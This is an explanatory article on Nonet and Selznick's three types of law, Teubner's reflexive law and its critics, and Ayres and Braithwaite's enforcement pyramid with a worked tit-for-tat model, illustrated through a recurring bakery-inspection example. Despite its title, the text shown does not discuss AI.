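# Nonet and Selznick's responsive law and its use in arguments for adaptive AI regulation

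## The 1978 book and its three types of law

Responsive law is a concept in the sociology of law that describes a legal order in which officials judge rules by the purposes the rules serve, and the people affected have a real part in making and criticising them. Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick set out the idea in *Law and Society in Transition* (1978), a 122-page book. They sorted legal orders into three types, repressive, autonomous and responsive, and argued that each of the first two creates pressures that lead towards the next. The Polish legal theorist Maciej Pichlak calls the scheme extremely influential but, in *Ideał legalności w koncepcji prawa Philipa Selznicka* ("The Ideal of Legality in Philip Selznick's Conception of Law", 2020), also finds the book a little superficial and abbreviated.

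Selznick (1919–2010) was an organisational theorist who taught sociology and law at the University of California, Berkeley, where he and Nonet belonged to the circle around the Center for the Study of Law and Society. In 1969 each published a study of how legal values grow inside one kind of institution, Nonet on a government agency and Selznick on the industrial workplace. *Law, Legitimacy, and Symbols* (1979), a review of their joint book by the political scientist Malcolm Feeley, points out that these earlier studies had ranked institutions on a single scale, from less legality to more. The 1978 book added distinct types of law.

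The book was a product of a bad decade for American institutions. In *The twilight of authority*, the sociologist Robert Nisbet (1969) described a "quickened erosion" of traditional authorities, among which he included the legal system, the church, the family and the university. *A Crisis of Moral Legitimacy?*, an essay in the magazine Dissent, contrasted most Americans' almost unqualified confidence in the courts, Congress and the presidency in the 1960s with the cynicism of the 1970s. Nonet and Selznick diagnosed a crisis in the authority of law itself.

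Their account of that crisis starts from Max Weber, the early twentieth-century German sociologist. Weber called the characteristic form of modern law formal rationality. Under it, legal professionals apply general rules through distinctively legal reasoning, whatever the outcome. Its rival is substantive rationality, the use of law to bring about particular social results. Weber saw signs that substantive rationality was gradually entering formal law, and worried that legal judgments would lose their precision if ethical or economic argument displaced legal concepts. The growth of the welfare and regulatory state made this worry a central problem. In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner equates Nonet and Selznick's autonomous law with Weber's formal rationality, and treats their responsive law as one answer to its breakdown.

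### The three types

Repressive law serves those in power, keeps order, and only weakly binds the people who make it. Feeley stresses that moralism is essential to this type, which distinguishes it from the rule of a gunman. Rulers claim that only force can protect the community and its morals, and many of the ruled believe them. Autonomous law is what most people mean by the rule of law. Courts are separate from politics, rules bind rulers as well as the ruled, and authority rests on fair procedure. Responsive law also aims to curb power, but it holds officials to the purposes behind the rules as well as to their wording.

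Nonet and Selznick compared the three types on ten dimensions. The Japanese publisher Yuhikaku reproduces the comparison in a web supplement, *法の三類型* ("The Three Types of Law"). Most of the cells below are translated from the Japanese, so their wording differs from the book's English.

| Dimension | Repressive law | Autonomous law | Responsive law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of law | Order | Legitimation | Competence |
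| Legitimacy | Defence of society; reason of state | Procedural fairness | Substantive justice |
| Rules | Crude but detailed; weak hold on the rule-makers | Elaborate; binding on rulers and ruled | Subject to principles and policies |
| Reasoning | Ad hoc, expedient, different from case to case | Strict adherence to legal authority; prone to formalism | Guided by purpose; officials widen their knowledge |
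| Discretion | Everywhere; opportunistic | Narrow, within limits set by rules | Wider, but officials must justify it by purpose |
| Coercion | Extensive; few restraints | Under legal restraints | A search for alternatives, such as incentives and self-sustaining duties |
| Morality | Communal morality with legal force; a morality of constraint | Institutional morality; chief concern is the integrity of the legal process | Civic morality; a morality of cooperation |
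| Politics | Law subordinate to power politics | Law "independent" of politics; separation of powers | Legal and political aims joined; powers blended |
| Expectations of obedience | Unconditional; disobedience is defiance | Only legally justified departures from rules | Disobedience weighed by the actual harm, and as a question about legitimacy |
| Participation | Submissive compliance; criticism is disloyalty | Access through established procedures; legal criticism emerges | Wider access, as legal and social advocacy join |

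In the first row, "legitimation" means showing that those who hold power use it rightfully. "Competence" means the ability of legal institutions to deal with the problems people bring to them.

An example shows how the rows work together. Suppose a city licenses bakeries and requires a worker to check every gas oven by hand each hour and sign a log. The rule dates from a time when a burner could go out and leak gas unnoticed. One bakery has installed ovens that shut off the gas if the flame goes out, and its staff have stopped keeping the log. An inspector visits and finds no entries for the past six months.

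Under repressive law, what happens next depends mostly on who the owner is. The inspector can close the shop, take a fine on the spot or ignore the violation, and nobody will ask for reasons. Calling the rule pointless counts as insolence. The city's own canteens may also lack oven logs, but no inspector will visit them.

Under autonomous law the owner is much safer. The inspector must show that the rule is valid, that it covers these ovens and that the staff broke it. The owner gets notice, a hearing and the same penalty as any other bakery owner. But the owner can't win by proving that the log has become useless, because that complaint belongs with the city council. Autonomous law tolerates an owner breaking the rule to test in court whether the council had the power to make it, but the court won't consider whether the rule is wise.

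A responsive inspector treats the missing log as the start of an inquiry. The log was meant to catch a leak within the hour, so the inspector asks whether the new ovens do that at least as well and whether the owner has test records to prove it. If so, the inspector may accept the automatic shut-off in place of the log, and must write down why. The agency then reviews the rule itself with bakery workers and neighbours, so that the next bakery doesn't depend on a sympathetic inspector. An owner who had dropped the log and kept the old ovens could still expect a firm response, because that would have done the harm the rule exists to prevent.

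### How one type leads to the next

Nonet and Selznick used the three types to describe how law changes as well as to classify legal orders. They claimed that forces that arise in one type of legal order tend to produce the next, a pattern they called "a determinate disposition to change" in a phrase Teubner quotes.

The first move begins with a weakness in repressive rule. Force can secure order for a while, but lasting rule needs consent, and consent needs some assurance that the rulers are acting rightfully. "Rulers have only limited credibility as certifiers of their own legitimacy," Nonet and Selznick wrote, in a passage quoted by the Australian legal scholar Vickovich (2013), in *Lawyers and the Legal Order in Early Modern England*. So they turn to judges. But a judge's approval helps only if the judge appears independent of government, with separate training, objective principles and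 a distinctive professional language. Rulers therefore have a reason to tolerate that independence. They strike something like a bargain with the judges, who leave the content of policy to the rulers and get control of procedure in return. Once judges have this standing, they can use it against the rulers.

Early modern England is the standard illustration. The judge Edward Coke angered James I by insisting that cases had to be decided by the "artificial reason" of the law, which took long study to acquire and which a king did not have. Vickovich uses the model to organise this history, and also argues that the common lawyers could restrain the Crown because gentry, yeomen and townspeople with property to protect supported them. But Vickovich cautions that the English story doesn't validate the model, and that whether a country makes the passage depends mostly on factors outside its legal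 institutions.

The second move comes from the success of autonomous law. When officials must justify their decisions by rules, many people learn to argue about rules. In the bakery example, the owner's lawyer will say that "gas oven" in the regulation can't sensibly include an oven that shuts itself off. To answer, the court has to consider what the regulation was meant to achieve, so ordinary legal work takes it a step outside strict formalism. After enough such cases, lawyers use purpose to attack rules as well as to interpret them. Participation spreads in a similar way. If the owner has a right to be heard, the workers who stand beside the ovens will ask why they have none, and groups begin to use litigation and hearings to press wider claims. Meanwhile, people lose patience with the rigidity of the rules. In Teubner's summary, autonomous law develops forms of reasoning and participation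 that break the bounds of formal thought.

In both moves the main pressure arises inside the legal system, a feature that several critics, Teubner among them, thought one-sided.

### Ideal types and stages

An ideal type, in Weber's sense, is a deliberately simplified description to compare with real cases; "ideal" here does not mean good. Nonet and Selznick said that any actual legal order or institution is likely to have a "mixed" character, with elements of all three types, though its "basic posture" may be closer to one of them. A single city can run its prisons repressively, its civil courts autonomously and its bakery inspections responsively. Even one institution can be hard to classify. Under Earl Warren, the US Supreme Court greatly expanded the rights of people accused of crimes. Feeley asks whether those rulings were autonomous, because they concerned procedure, or responsive,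 because they pursued an ideal of how a civilised society treats the accused.

Responsive law is an "ideal" in both senses, since it is an analytical category and also something Nonet and Selznick hoped for. The publisher's summary of the later edition describes it as their "reasoned effort to realize an ideal of polity". The hope has a long history. The American legal realists of the early twentieth century wanted law to respond to social needs, and Roscoe Pound's sociological jurisprudence asked judges to take account of the social facts on which they acted. Feeley adds the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and John Dewey to this tradition, and links repressive law to Hobbes, John Austin and Marx, and autonomous law to Hans Kelsen.

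The three types are stages only in a weak sense. According to Nonet and Selznick, a developmental model identifies typical stresses and adaptations. These "suggest the direction of change" but "cannot tell us what will actually happen", because conditions vary and other forces work against the change. Feeley found this so tentative that he wondered why they had used a developmental model at all. The most useful reply, quoted by Vickovich, comes from Selznick's biographer Martin Krygier, who reads the sequence as the order in which a society must solve its problems. A society must have basic order before it can do much about arbitrary power, and it must have curbed arbitrary power before it can safely ask legal institutions to help solve complicated social problems. Some stages come first "not always in time or importance but as stages in successful development". This reading is more modest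 and more plausible than a law of history, since it allows that a country can skip or reverse the sequence, though the country will probably suffer for it.

### How responsive law is meant to work

In responsive law, officials may criticise and revise a rule when it no longer serves its purpose, a principle Nonet and Selznick called the "sovereignty of purpose". Open-textured standards and rules that specify results replace detailed commands. The purpose can restrain people only if it is definite enough to show when a rule fails to serve it. An inspector can test whether a rule meets the purpose "detect a gas leak within an hour", but "safety" would justify either keeping the bakery log or scrapping it.

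As a result, officials have more discretion and a greater duty to explain how they use it. Under autonomous law, the inspector could justify a decision simply by citing the rule. Responsive law also requires the inspector to connect the decision to the purpose, which takes facts about ovens, leaks and how bakeries run. The table lists this as officials widening their knowledge. Teubner describes legal inquiry turning into something close to social policy analysis.

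Courts are badly placed to do this work, hence the call for "regulation, not adjudication". A court decides a dispute that someone brings to it about past events, and then the case is over. A regulator in Nonet and Selznick's sense keeps working on the problem, deciding what policies the purpose requires, trying them and correcting them. In the bakery case, a court can rule on one missing log, while an agency can find out how many bakeries have the new ovens and rewrite the requirement for all of them.

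A hierarchical agency might still fail, because its junior staff follow instructions and its senior staff never inspect an oven. Nonet and Selznick therefore looked to "post-bureaucratic" organisations, which have less hierarchy and give people at every level more room to use judgment and question orders. This is the hardest part of the scheme for an ordinary public body to put into practice. An inspector who can vary a requirement needs training, time and colleagues who will check the reasoning, and a department with forty inspectors and nine thousand premises may have none of these.

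The last element is institutional design, together with what Nonet and Selznick called institutional diagnosis. Officials look for the arrangement that keeps producing a problem and try to rebuild it, whereas a court would only punish the latest instance. Teubner reports the aim as "enablement and facilitation", meaning that lawmakers set up organisations, procedures and areas of responsibility within which people can negotiate, plan and regulate themselves. The city might require every bakery to have a safety committee with power to stop the ovens, but let the committee choose its checks. Teubner later separated this element from the pursuit of substantive results and built his own theory on it. In his introduction to the reissued book, written long after 1978, Robert Kagan gives his own, more managerial version of the idea, in which people periodically study courts, police departments and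 regulatory agencies and redesign them to meet public expectations.

Attitudes to disobedience change too. If a rule has lost its point, widespread breach is evidence about the rule as well as the people breaking it. When half the bakeries in a city have stopped keeping the log, a responsive agency tries to find out why before fining them.

### Integrity and the risk of regression

The first and third columns of the table show a danger of responsive law, which is that it can resemble repressive law in practice. Officials under both have wide discretion, work without a strict separation between law and politics, and are willing to set a rule aside. An inspector might waive the log because the ovens are safe or because the owner is the mayor's cousin, and the action is the same in either case.

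Nonet and Selznick preferred "responsive" to "open" or "adaptive" because repressive law is already adaptive, in that its officials bend to whatever the powerful want at the moment. Autonomous law addresses this problem by insulating legal institutions from outside pressure, but the insulation leads to formalism. Responsive law is supposed to selectively readmit outside influence. Its officials change rules and methods in response to new facts and claims while keeping to the purposes and values that define the institution. This faithfulness is institutional integrity, and without it responsiveness is only opportunism.

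Selznick gave his fullest account of integrity much later, in *The Moral Commonwealth* (1992). In Pichlak's reconstruction, an organisation is a tool for a defined task, and it becomes an institution as people come to value it for more than that task. A master ideal holds the institution's values together. For law, that ideal is legality, which Selznick had defined in 1969 as the gradual reduction of arbitrariness in legal rules and in how officials apply them. Integrity in this sense requires more than consistency, since an agency that always gave way to the largest bakery chain would be consistent but would lack integrity. Pichlak also points out that officials must obey the law as it stands before anyone can trust them to pursue its ideals. Responsive law therefore still depends on the strictness of autonomous law, which it also deepens.

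That dependence makes the arrangement fragile. Feeley reports Nonet and Selznick's view that autonomous law is especially unstable, and that pressures to loosen its rules can easily turn it into either of the other two types. They regarded responsive law as a precarious ideal. Whether a society can achieve it, or should even try, depends on how urgent its problems are and what resources it has to meet them.

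Suppose an oven explodes and kills six people, and the mayor tells the inspectors to shut any bakery that looks doubtful and worry about reasons later. The inspectors already have the discretion to do this, but now they no longer have to justify each closure by its purpose. The bakeries are back under repressive law overnight, probably with public approval, even though the council hasn't changed the regulations. The slide can also be slow. Bakery owners who meet the agency every month may persuade it to accept weaker and weaker substitutes for the log, each with written reasons. To catch this, someone outside the meetings has to be able to read the reasons, compare them with the leak records, and ask whether an owner unknown to the agency would have got the same answer.

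## Teubner's reflexive law and the dispute over legal evolution

In his 1979 review, Feeley accepted the three types and found the discussion of legal styles insightful, but he saw "little to convince the reader" that the types follow one another in sequence. He thought it would have been enough to claim that every legal system has repressive, autonomous and responsive features in permanent tension. On this view, the public may notice one of these features more in some periods without those periods being stages of development.

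Feeley objected in part that nobody could test the sequence. Nonet and Selznick expected it to hold for the "broad sweep of history", and Feeley couldn't tell whether they meant the whole of Western civilisation or the United States since Vietnam. Most of their examples were Anglo-American, they did not refer to non-Western law, and the word "legislation" did not appear in the index. Feeley also pointed out that judges can write in one style and act in another. In the early twentieth century the US Supreme Court wrote mechanical, rule-bound opinions, which fit the autonomous type, while often ignoring precedent and inventing distinctions to reach conservative results. It blocked reforms that legislatures had passed, which looks repressive, but its decisions matched the views of the business-minded public of the day, which could even count as responsive. If one court at one time fits all three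 types, a historian can find almost any sequence by choosing which evidence to look at.

Feeley also objected that Nonet and Selznick looked for the causes of legal change inside law, and so wrote very little about politics in a book about authority. He suggested that their types might suit political authority better than law. Four years later Teubner made a similar complaint about causes, but he wanted more evolutionary theory, not less as Feeley had.

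### Two ideas inside responsive law

Teubner wrote the first draft of his 1983 article at Berkeley, where he was giving a seminar on comparative legal theory and where Nonet and Selznick were both present. He accepted much of their diagnosis but argued that they had used one name for two different things.

In Teubner's reading, responsive law combines two kinds of rationality. Substantive rationality is the pursuit of particular results, and it covers the sovereignty of purpose, result-oriented rules and the turn from adjudication to regulation. Under what he called reflexive rationality, lawmakers set up the bodies and procedures through which people will settle a matter, and leave the result to those people.

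Teubner found this second idea in the book's call for institutional design and in its passages on the politicisation of law, which describe new ways into the legal process, such as class actions and the representation of group interests. These bring in new parties and conflicts but don't dictate the outcome. In the bakery case, a council makes substantive law if it orders every bakery to halve its gas leaks, and reflexive law if it orders every bakery to have a safety committee that includes workers. Nonet and Selznick had treated purpose and participation as parts of one movement, so they had little reason to ask whether law could pursue one without the other.

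### "Law without society"

Teubner thought that whether the mixture could last depended on the society around the law, but the 1978 model gave outside forces only a marginal role. They could help or block a development, but the legal system set its direction. "In this respect we seem to have a law without society," he wrote. He also didn't want to treat law as a reflection of the economy. He thought social pressures change law only after lawyers put them into legal terms. For example, a run of oven explosions has no legal effect until somebody makes it into a negligence claim, a licence condition or a bill.

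For his account of society he drew on two German theorists with seemingly irreconcilable positions, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

Habermas argued that a government that tries to correct markets runs into three connected crises. It doesn't know enough, because the economy is too complicated for any agency to model and the demands on economic policy contradict each other. It also needs mass support for its decisions, because people who might accept a low wage as a market outcome hold the state responsible once the state manages the economy. And it can't create the values that would secure this support, because culture develops according to its own logic. Habermas concluded that modern people, who no longer agree on ultimate grounds, can accept a decision only if they accept the procedure that produced it. He wanted law to serve as an "external constitution"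 for areas such as schooling and family life, protecting people's ability to work things out among themselves.

Luhmann argued that modern society consists of specialised systems such as the economy, science, politics, education and law, each with its own way of judging what matters. A manager asks whether a drug will sell, for example, while a chemist asks whether the trial was sound. Each system has become too complex for any other to control, and no central body can direct them all. Pushing one system's logic to its limit creates problems that the others can't solve. Coordination therefore has to come from restraint within each system, which Luhmann called "reflexion". Teubner's reflexive law is law that helps other systems develop this restraint and also practises it, by limiting what lawmakers try to control.

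Both arguments are objections to law that commands results, and they are much weaker as objections to law that organises how people decide. Teubner concluded that the two halves of responsive law were unlikely to stay together and that the reflexive half was more likely to last. He cited schools and welfare, where critics had found that detailed legal programmes either failed or succeeded but destroyed established patterns of life. He also called his conclusion "merely hypothetical" and said it needed strong empirical testing.

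Habermas and Luhmann give reasons to expect that ambitious regulation will disappoint people. It doesn't follow that legislatures will do less of it, since they often respond to a disappointing statute by passing another one.

### Three kinds of law and one contract

Teubner compared formal, substantive and reflexive law by what justifies each, what each does for the rest of society, and how each works internally.

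| | Formal law | Substantive law | Reflexive law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Individual autonomy: private people choose their own ends | Collective regulation, to make up for the failings of markets | Control of self-regulation, so that forms of social cooperation fit together |
| External function | Gives a market economy a stable framework and helps to legitimate the political system | Changes the behaviour that markets would otherwise produce | Shapes how social bodies deliberate internally and coordinate with others |
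| Internal structure | Precise rules, applied by deduction | Purposive programmes, carried out through regulations, standards and principles | Rules about procedure, organisation and decision-making powers |

His own example was a disputed contract. Suppose a small bakery has signed a five-year contract to buy flour from the only mill in the region, at a price it can no longer afford.

Under formal law, a judge asks whether the contract meets general conditions, such as a "meeting of the minds". If the baker understood the terms and agreed to them, he or she must pay. The judge does not consider the mill's monopoly or whether the town loses its bakery.

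Under substantive law, the legislature or the court looks at the contract's terms and might cap the price of flour or cut the contract to one year. To do this well, officials need to know what a fair price is, which depends on the harvest, the mill's costs and what other bakeries would pay.

Under reflexive law, officials regulate how the parties bargain. They might allow the region's bakeries to negotiate together and require the mill to disclose its costs. Teubner also wanted mechanisms of "public responsibility" that make the parties consider effects on outsiders, so people living downstream of the mill might be heard. The parties can then agree on any price, including a high one.

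The example shows how reflexive law differs from simple deregulation. A deregulator would leave the mill's monopoly alone, whereas Teubner was prepared to redistribute property rights to change who holds power in a negotiation. Officials no longer need to know the right price of flour, but they now have the difficulty of judging when bargaining power is equal enough, and some will be tempted to judge that by the price.

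Teubner's best real case was collective bargaining, where the law shapes the organisation, procedures and powers of unions and employers but controls wages only indirectly. For consumers, he pointed to semi-public German bodies such as Stiftung Warentest, which tests products and publishes the results. He admitted that this was a "shaky example", because organising consumers may not overcome producers' advantages in power and information. Where organising fails, he suggested, judges could use broad standards such as "good faith" to imitate the bargain that a working process would have reached. But a judge who does this is deciding the terms, and it is hard to see how the parties could distinguish this from substantive law. His third case was companies, where he wanted legal rules on internal structure, rather than outside supervision, to make managers deal with the harm their firm does to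 outsiders.

### Blankenburg's attack

The main reply to Teubner was *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, by the sociologist Erhard Blankenburg (1984). Blankenburg had done empirical research on German labour courts, and *A Purified Sociology of Law*, a critique of Luhmann, describes a "schism" in West German legal sociology between empirical researchers and grand theorists. It also calls Teubner Luhmann's "mouthpiece" in legal doctrine.

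Blankenburg argued that responsive law and reflexive law were both proposals for good law presented as history. Legal evolutionists, he said, describe the past as progress out of barbarism and then use the direction of that progress to say how law should develop. He was easier on Nonet and Selznick, who had called responsive law a precarious ideal and conceded that repression might return. Teubner, he thought, had taken their vision and treated it as though it had passed an empirical test.

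Blankenburg's historical evidence is strong. Theorists of legal evolution needed a formalist past, and they usually found it in the German scholars of the nineteenth century. But Bernhard Windscheid, supposedly an arch-formalist, told interpreters to consider the value of the outcome. Frederick the Great wanted Prussia's General Law to be so precise that many advocates would become unnecessary, yet it left a great deal of regulation to guilds and landed gentry. It therefore met Teubner's criteria for reflexive law about two centuries before Teubner proposed them. Blankenburg found formal, substantive and procedural elements in every continental tradition and in the common law. He saw legal change as closer to a cycle, in which lawmakers formalise the law and their successors loosen it again. Law had even shrunk in some areas, as when no-fault divorce made evidence of guilt irrelevant.

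He also denied that new forms replace old ones. Participatory, goal-oriented organisations had spread, but rule-bound bureaucracies remained, and some of the new organisations had so many procedures for participation that people wished for an old-fashioned hierarchy.

His most practical argument was that reflexive law produces more regulation. A legislature enters a new field without knowing what to require, so it prescribes only a procedure. People who dislike a decision can then challenge the procedure in court, and judges build up precedents. The new boards and supervisory agencies also use their discretion to write detailed rules. After some years the field has a large body of substantive law, most of which the legislature never voted on.

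Blankenburg then reviewed Teubner's cases. Workers had created collective bargaining by striking, often illegally, and legislators later moved to control it. British unions boycotted the procedures of the Industrial Relations Act in the early 1970s until the government had to withdraw it. German legislation aimed to prevent unjust dismissals, but the labour courts mostly heard from employees who had already lost their jobs, and usually dealt with the money owed to them. Larger firms wrote more internal rules to stay out of court. Consumer bodies relied more on publicity than on legal powers. In German schools, critics said the arrangements for receiving criticism had served to deflect it.

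Not all of this criticism succeeds. Teubner's claim that labour law works by organising bargaining can be true whoever invented bargaining. But the labour courts and the schools do show that a well-designed procedure can run for years without serving its purpose.

### Teubner's rejoinder

In *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, Teubner (1984) partly retreated from his 1983 account of reflexive law as a new "evolutionary" stage. He now said that legal evolution comes from variation, selection and retention, inside law and in the social systems around it, rather than from a necessary progression through ever higher stages. He still insisted that the welfare state had profoundly transformed law, and that this was more than another turn of Blankenburg's cycle.

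Teubner then rebuilt the theory on autopoiesis, a concept that the biologist Humberto Maturana and his colleagues had developed to describe living things. An autopoietic system produces its own components out of its own components, as a cell does. On this view, a legal decision is valid because of a rule, and the rule is valid because decisions apply it. Outside events matter to law only once they enter it as a case or as new legislation. The economy and other systems are closed in the same way, so a legislature can't directly change how a business works. It can only disturb the business and see what happens. For example, lawmakers may intend a fine to condemn a firm's conduct, but the firm's accountants may record it as a cost.

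Teubner thought this explained why substantive law so often fails to achieve its aims. Lawmakers assume that a goal leads directly to a statute and the statute to changed behaviour. He advised them to treat other systems as "black boxes", observing their inputs and outputs, learning the regularities, and adjusting the interaction without claiming to understand the inside. The advice is sensible, and a regulator could follow it without believing anything about autopoiesis.

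Teubner also said that he had never promised less law. He expected legalisation to continue and hoped that its quality would change, so his reply does not rebut Blankenburg's prediction of more regulation. He did not return to the labour, consumer and school cases. In a footnote, he declined to discuss at length the charge that grand concepts such as reflexive law are normative projections. He came close to conceding Blankenburg's point there when he added that these concepts are "not theories about law but strategic models of law", which help law to transform itself.

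The new foundation soon drew an objection from Luhmann. In *Einige Probleme mit „reflexivem Recht“* (1985) ("Some Problems with 'Reflexive Law'"), he argued that closed systems can regulate only themselves. If law is closed too, it is unclear how it could organise self-regulation elsewhere. Ubilla (2024), in *Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms*, reconstructs a second worry of Luhmann's, which doesn't depend on systems theory. People need law to hold their expectations steady even when events disappoint them, and a legal system that keeps adjusting to new facts may stop providing that stability. Ubilla thinks that suitable legal forms can combine stability with learning, and gives the example of a new Chilean property right for environmental conservation. He adds that whether a particular form achieves this is an empirical question.

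According to Elmauer and Kroschinsky's *A teoria crítica dos sistemas de Gunther Teubner* ("Gunther Teubner's Critical Systems Theory", 2025), Habermas objected in 1992 that Teubner let a single communication belong to two systems at once, although the systems' closure should rule this out. Teubner changed his position considerably and spent much of the 1990s on legal pluralism, the study of legal orders that exist alongside the state's.

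### The types without the sequence

The publisher's summary of Nonet and Selznick's reissued book calls the typology its "most enduring contribution", and the dispute supports that judgment. Despite Feeley's and Blankenburg's objections, one can still ask whether a particular statute, agency or decision is mainly repressive, autonomous or responsive. The warning about regression also still applies, because it concerns what officials do with unchecked discretion, which they can have in any period. If Feeley is right that the three elements always coexist, the warning is more urgent, because every legal order retains a repressive element.

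The pressures that Nonet and Selznick described can also still be treated as hypotheses about particular institutions. Lawyers who have to argue about rules will plausibly start to argue about purposes, and a researcher could check this in one agency over ten years. Krygier's reading becomes a claim that safe responsive law depends on first restraining arbitrary power. That claim needs evidence from cases, which the order of a book's chapters can't provide.

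Without the sequence of stages, the argument from direction fails. Nobody can dismiss a rigid rule as a leftover from an earlier stage, or recommend responsive law on the ground that law is heading there anyway. The later history of these ideas also suggests that the theory did not settle which way law should go. Zumbansen (2009), in *Law after the Welfare State*, argues that responsive and reflexive law began as attempts to save the welfare state's ambitions by making legal intervention better at learning, and that advocates of free markets later used the same theoretical tools to argue for the state's retreat.

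Teubner's distinction between substantive and reflexive law needs no theory of history either, and it shows a choice that the 1978 book left unclear. Suppose a bakery's safety committee, properly elected and fully informed, votes to keep the old ovens and stop the hourly checks. The council must accept the vote or redesign the committee under purely reflexive law, whereas the inspector overrules the vote under substantive law. Nonet and Selznick's inspector would probably have to overrule it too, because purpose is sovereign in responsive law, and the workers on the committee would learn that their participation counted only if they reached the right answer.

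## From responsive law to responsive regulation

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, is the best-known account of what a regulator should do when a firm does not comply with an order. In their theory, also called responsive regulation, the regulator bases its response on how the firm behaves. The evidence suggests that they drew on Nonet and Selznick's idea to some extent, but did not simply apply it to business, as the shared word "responsive" might imply.

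### What the 1992 book took from the 1978 one

Ayres and Braithwaite thank Selznick, among many others, for comments on their manuscript. They write that their ideas "bear many of the marks" of responsive law, and list flexibility, a purposive focus on competence, participatory citizenship and negotiation. But they doubt that the three types of law are evolutionary stages, and they disclaim "any grand theoretical aspirations". At the end of their chapter on enforcement, they cite Nonet and Selznick's warning that a move to responsive law can throw away the protections of autonomous law. The index has no other entries for the pair, and none for Teubner.

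The documented influence of responsive law on responsive regulation consists of an attitude and a warning. The mechanisms came from elsewhere. Braithwaite had proposed that firms write their own rules in a 1982 article, and had set out the enforcement pyramid in *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), which drew on his research into coal mine safety. He notes on his website that the name "responsive regulation" came into use for this work only after Ayres joined. The sociologist Susan Silbey had already used the phrase in 1984 for something she was criticising. The Regulatory Frontlines blog post *Responsive regulation (2)* finds "parallels" between the 1978 and 1992 books, which is a fair word for most of the overlap.

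Ayres and Braithwaite draw more visibly on Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982). They cite it for the claim that heavy punishment leads an industry to organise resistance, and for its picture of inspectors who chase simple, visible violations while missing the underlying problem. They also borrow its ideal of "regulatory reasonableness". Kagan, who later edited the 2001 edition of Nonet and Selznick's book, may have brought responsive law into regulation, but this is unproven. His introduction to that edition came nine years too late to influence Ayres and Braithwaite, and they use the 1982 book for its observations about inspectors and firms, without connecting it to responsive law.

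### The enforcement pyramid

In the 1980s many scholars of regulation thought that firms obey only when they fear punishment, while most regulators preferred persuasion. Braithwaite's interviews in mines, drug companies and nursing homes convinced him that both groups were right about some managers, and often about the same manager on different days. An inspector who threatens a conscientious nurse insults her and loses her help, but one who trusts a cynical owner gets cheated. Ayres and Braithwaite quote Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War. He estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would obey as long as the threat to the 5 per cent was credible.

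An inspector usually can't tell these firms apart in advance. The pyramid lets the firm's conduct do the sorting. Suppose a bakery has old ovens and has disconnected its gas alarm:

1. The inspector explains the danger and agrees a date for the repair. Most cases should end here.
2. If the date passes, the agency sends a warning letter.
3. If the owner ignores the letter, the agency imposes a civil fine.
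4. If the owner pays and carries on, the agency brings a criminal prosecution.
5. If a conviction changes nothing, the agency shuts the bakery or suspends its licence for a time.
6. As a last resort, it revokes the licence for good.

If the owner reconnects the alarm at any point, the inspector goes back to being friendly. The figure is a pyramid because the width of each layer represents the share of enforcement that happens there. These layers suit workplace safety or nursing homes, but Ayres and Braithwaite expected other fields, such as banking, to need different ones.

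The middle levels of the pyramid matter as much as the top. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls such a gap between warnings and the most severe sanction a "broken pyramid". He contrasts it with Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007, under which the regulator can issue compliance notices, obtain written undertakings, seek prohibition orders and demand fixed payments before it prosecutes. Fines work on owners who weigh the financial consequences, but the top sanctions, such as loss of a licence, are needed for an owner who would rather go bankrupt than take orders.

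Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to keep all this in the background. In their example, an auditor treats a taxpayer who has made an honest mistake as a cheat, and from then on the taxpayer cares only about beating the auditor. If the auditor had assumed good faith, the taxpayer would probably have apologised and paid.

### The tit-for-tat game

The political scientist John Scholz had modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do it. A firm can comply with the aim of a rule or evade it. A regulator can cooperate, which includes overlooking technical breaches by a firm that meets the aim, or punish. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the firm's listed first.

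| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are conventionally labelled T for the temptation to cheat (5), R for the reward of cooperation (3), P for mutual punishment (1) and S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone (0). If the two meet only once, the firm does better by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator does better by punishing, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3.

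Repeated meetings change this. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator cooperates in the first round and then copies the firm's last move. Let w be the weight the firm puts on the next round relative to this one, reflecting both its impatience and the chance that there will be a next round. A firm that always complies earns 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

The firm can cheat in two ways, and no other pattern of cheating beats the better of them. The first is to evade in every round, which earns 5 once and then 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Always complying is at least as good if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2. The second is to alternate. The firm evades and gets 5, complies in the next round while the regulator is still punishing it and gets 0, and then evades again once the regulator has forgiven it. This pattern is worth 5/(1 − w²), and always complying is at least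 as good only if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. For compliance to be at least as good as both patterns, w must therefore be at least 2/3.

Suppose a bakery owner thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of facing the same agency next year, and values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's. Then w is 0.63, which lies between the two thresholds. Steady compliance is worth about 8.1 and permanent evasion about 6.7, but alternating is worth about 8.3, so the owner's best plan is to alternate between evasion and compliance, starting with evasion.

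Escalating sanctions can bring this owner into compliance. If tougher sanctions lower P to −1 and S to −2, the thresholds fall to 1/3 and 2/5, and compliance becomes the best plan at 0.63. The thresholds depend entirely on the payoffs. In Scholz's own pollution example, the firm's costs are $1 million if it exploits a trusting regulator, $2 million if both cooperate, $3 million if neither does, and $4 million if it cooperates but the regulator treats it harshly anyway. Both formulas then give 1/2.

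The result depends on assumptions that a real agency has to check. The parties must expect to meet again, so it does not apply to a traveller who cheats customs once and flies home. The regulator must be able to tell evasion from compliance, because mistaking evasion for compliance makes cheating more attractive, and the opposite mistake reduces the benefit of honesty. The firm must also believe that the top sanction is a real threat. Ayres and Braithwaite describe British water pollution inspectors who bluffed firms by threatening prosecution, which would have brought only a trivial fine, and an Australian broadcasting regulator whose chairman told the press in 1987 that the agency was "a toothless tiger".

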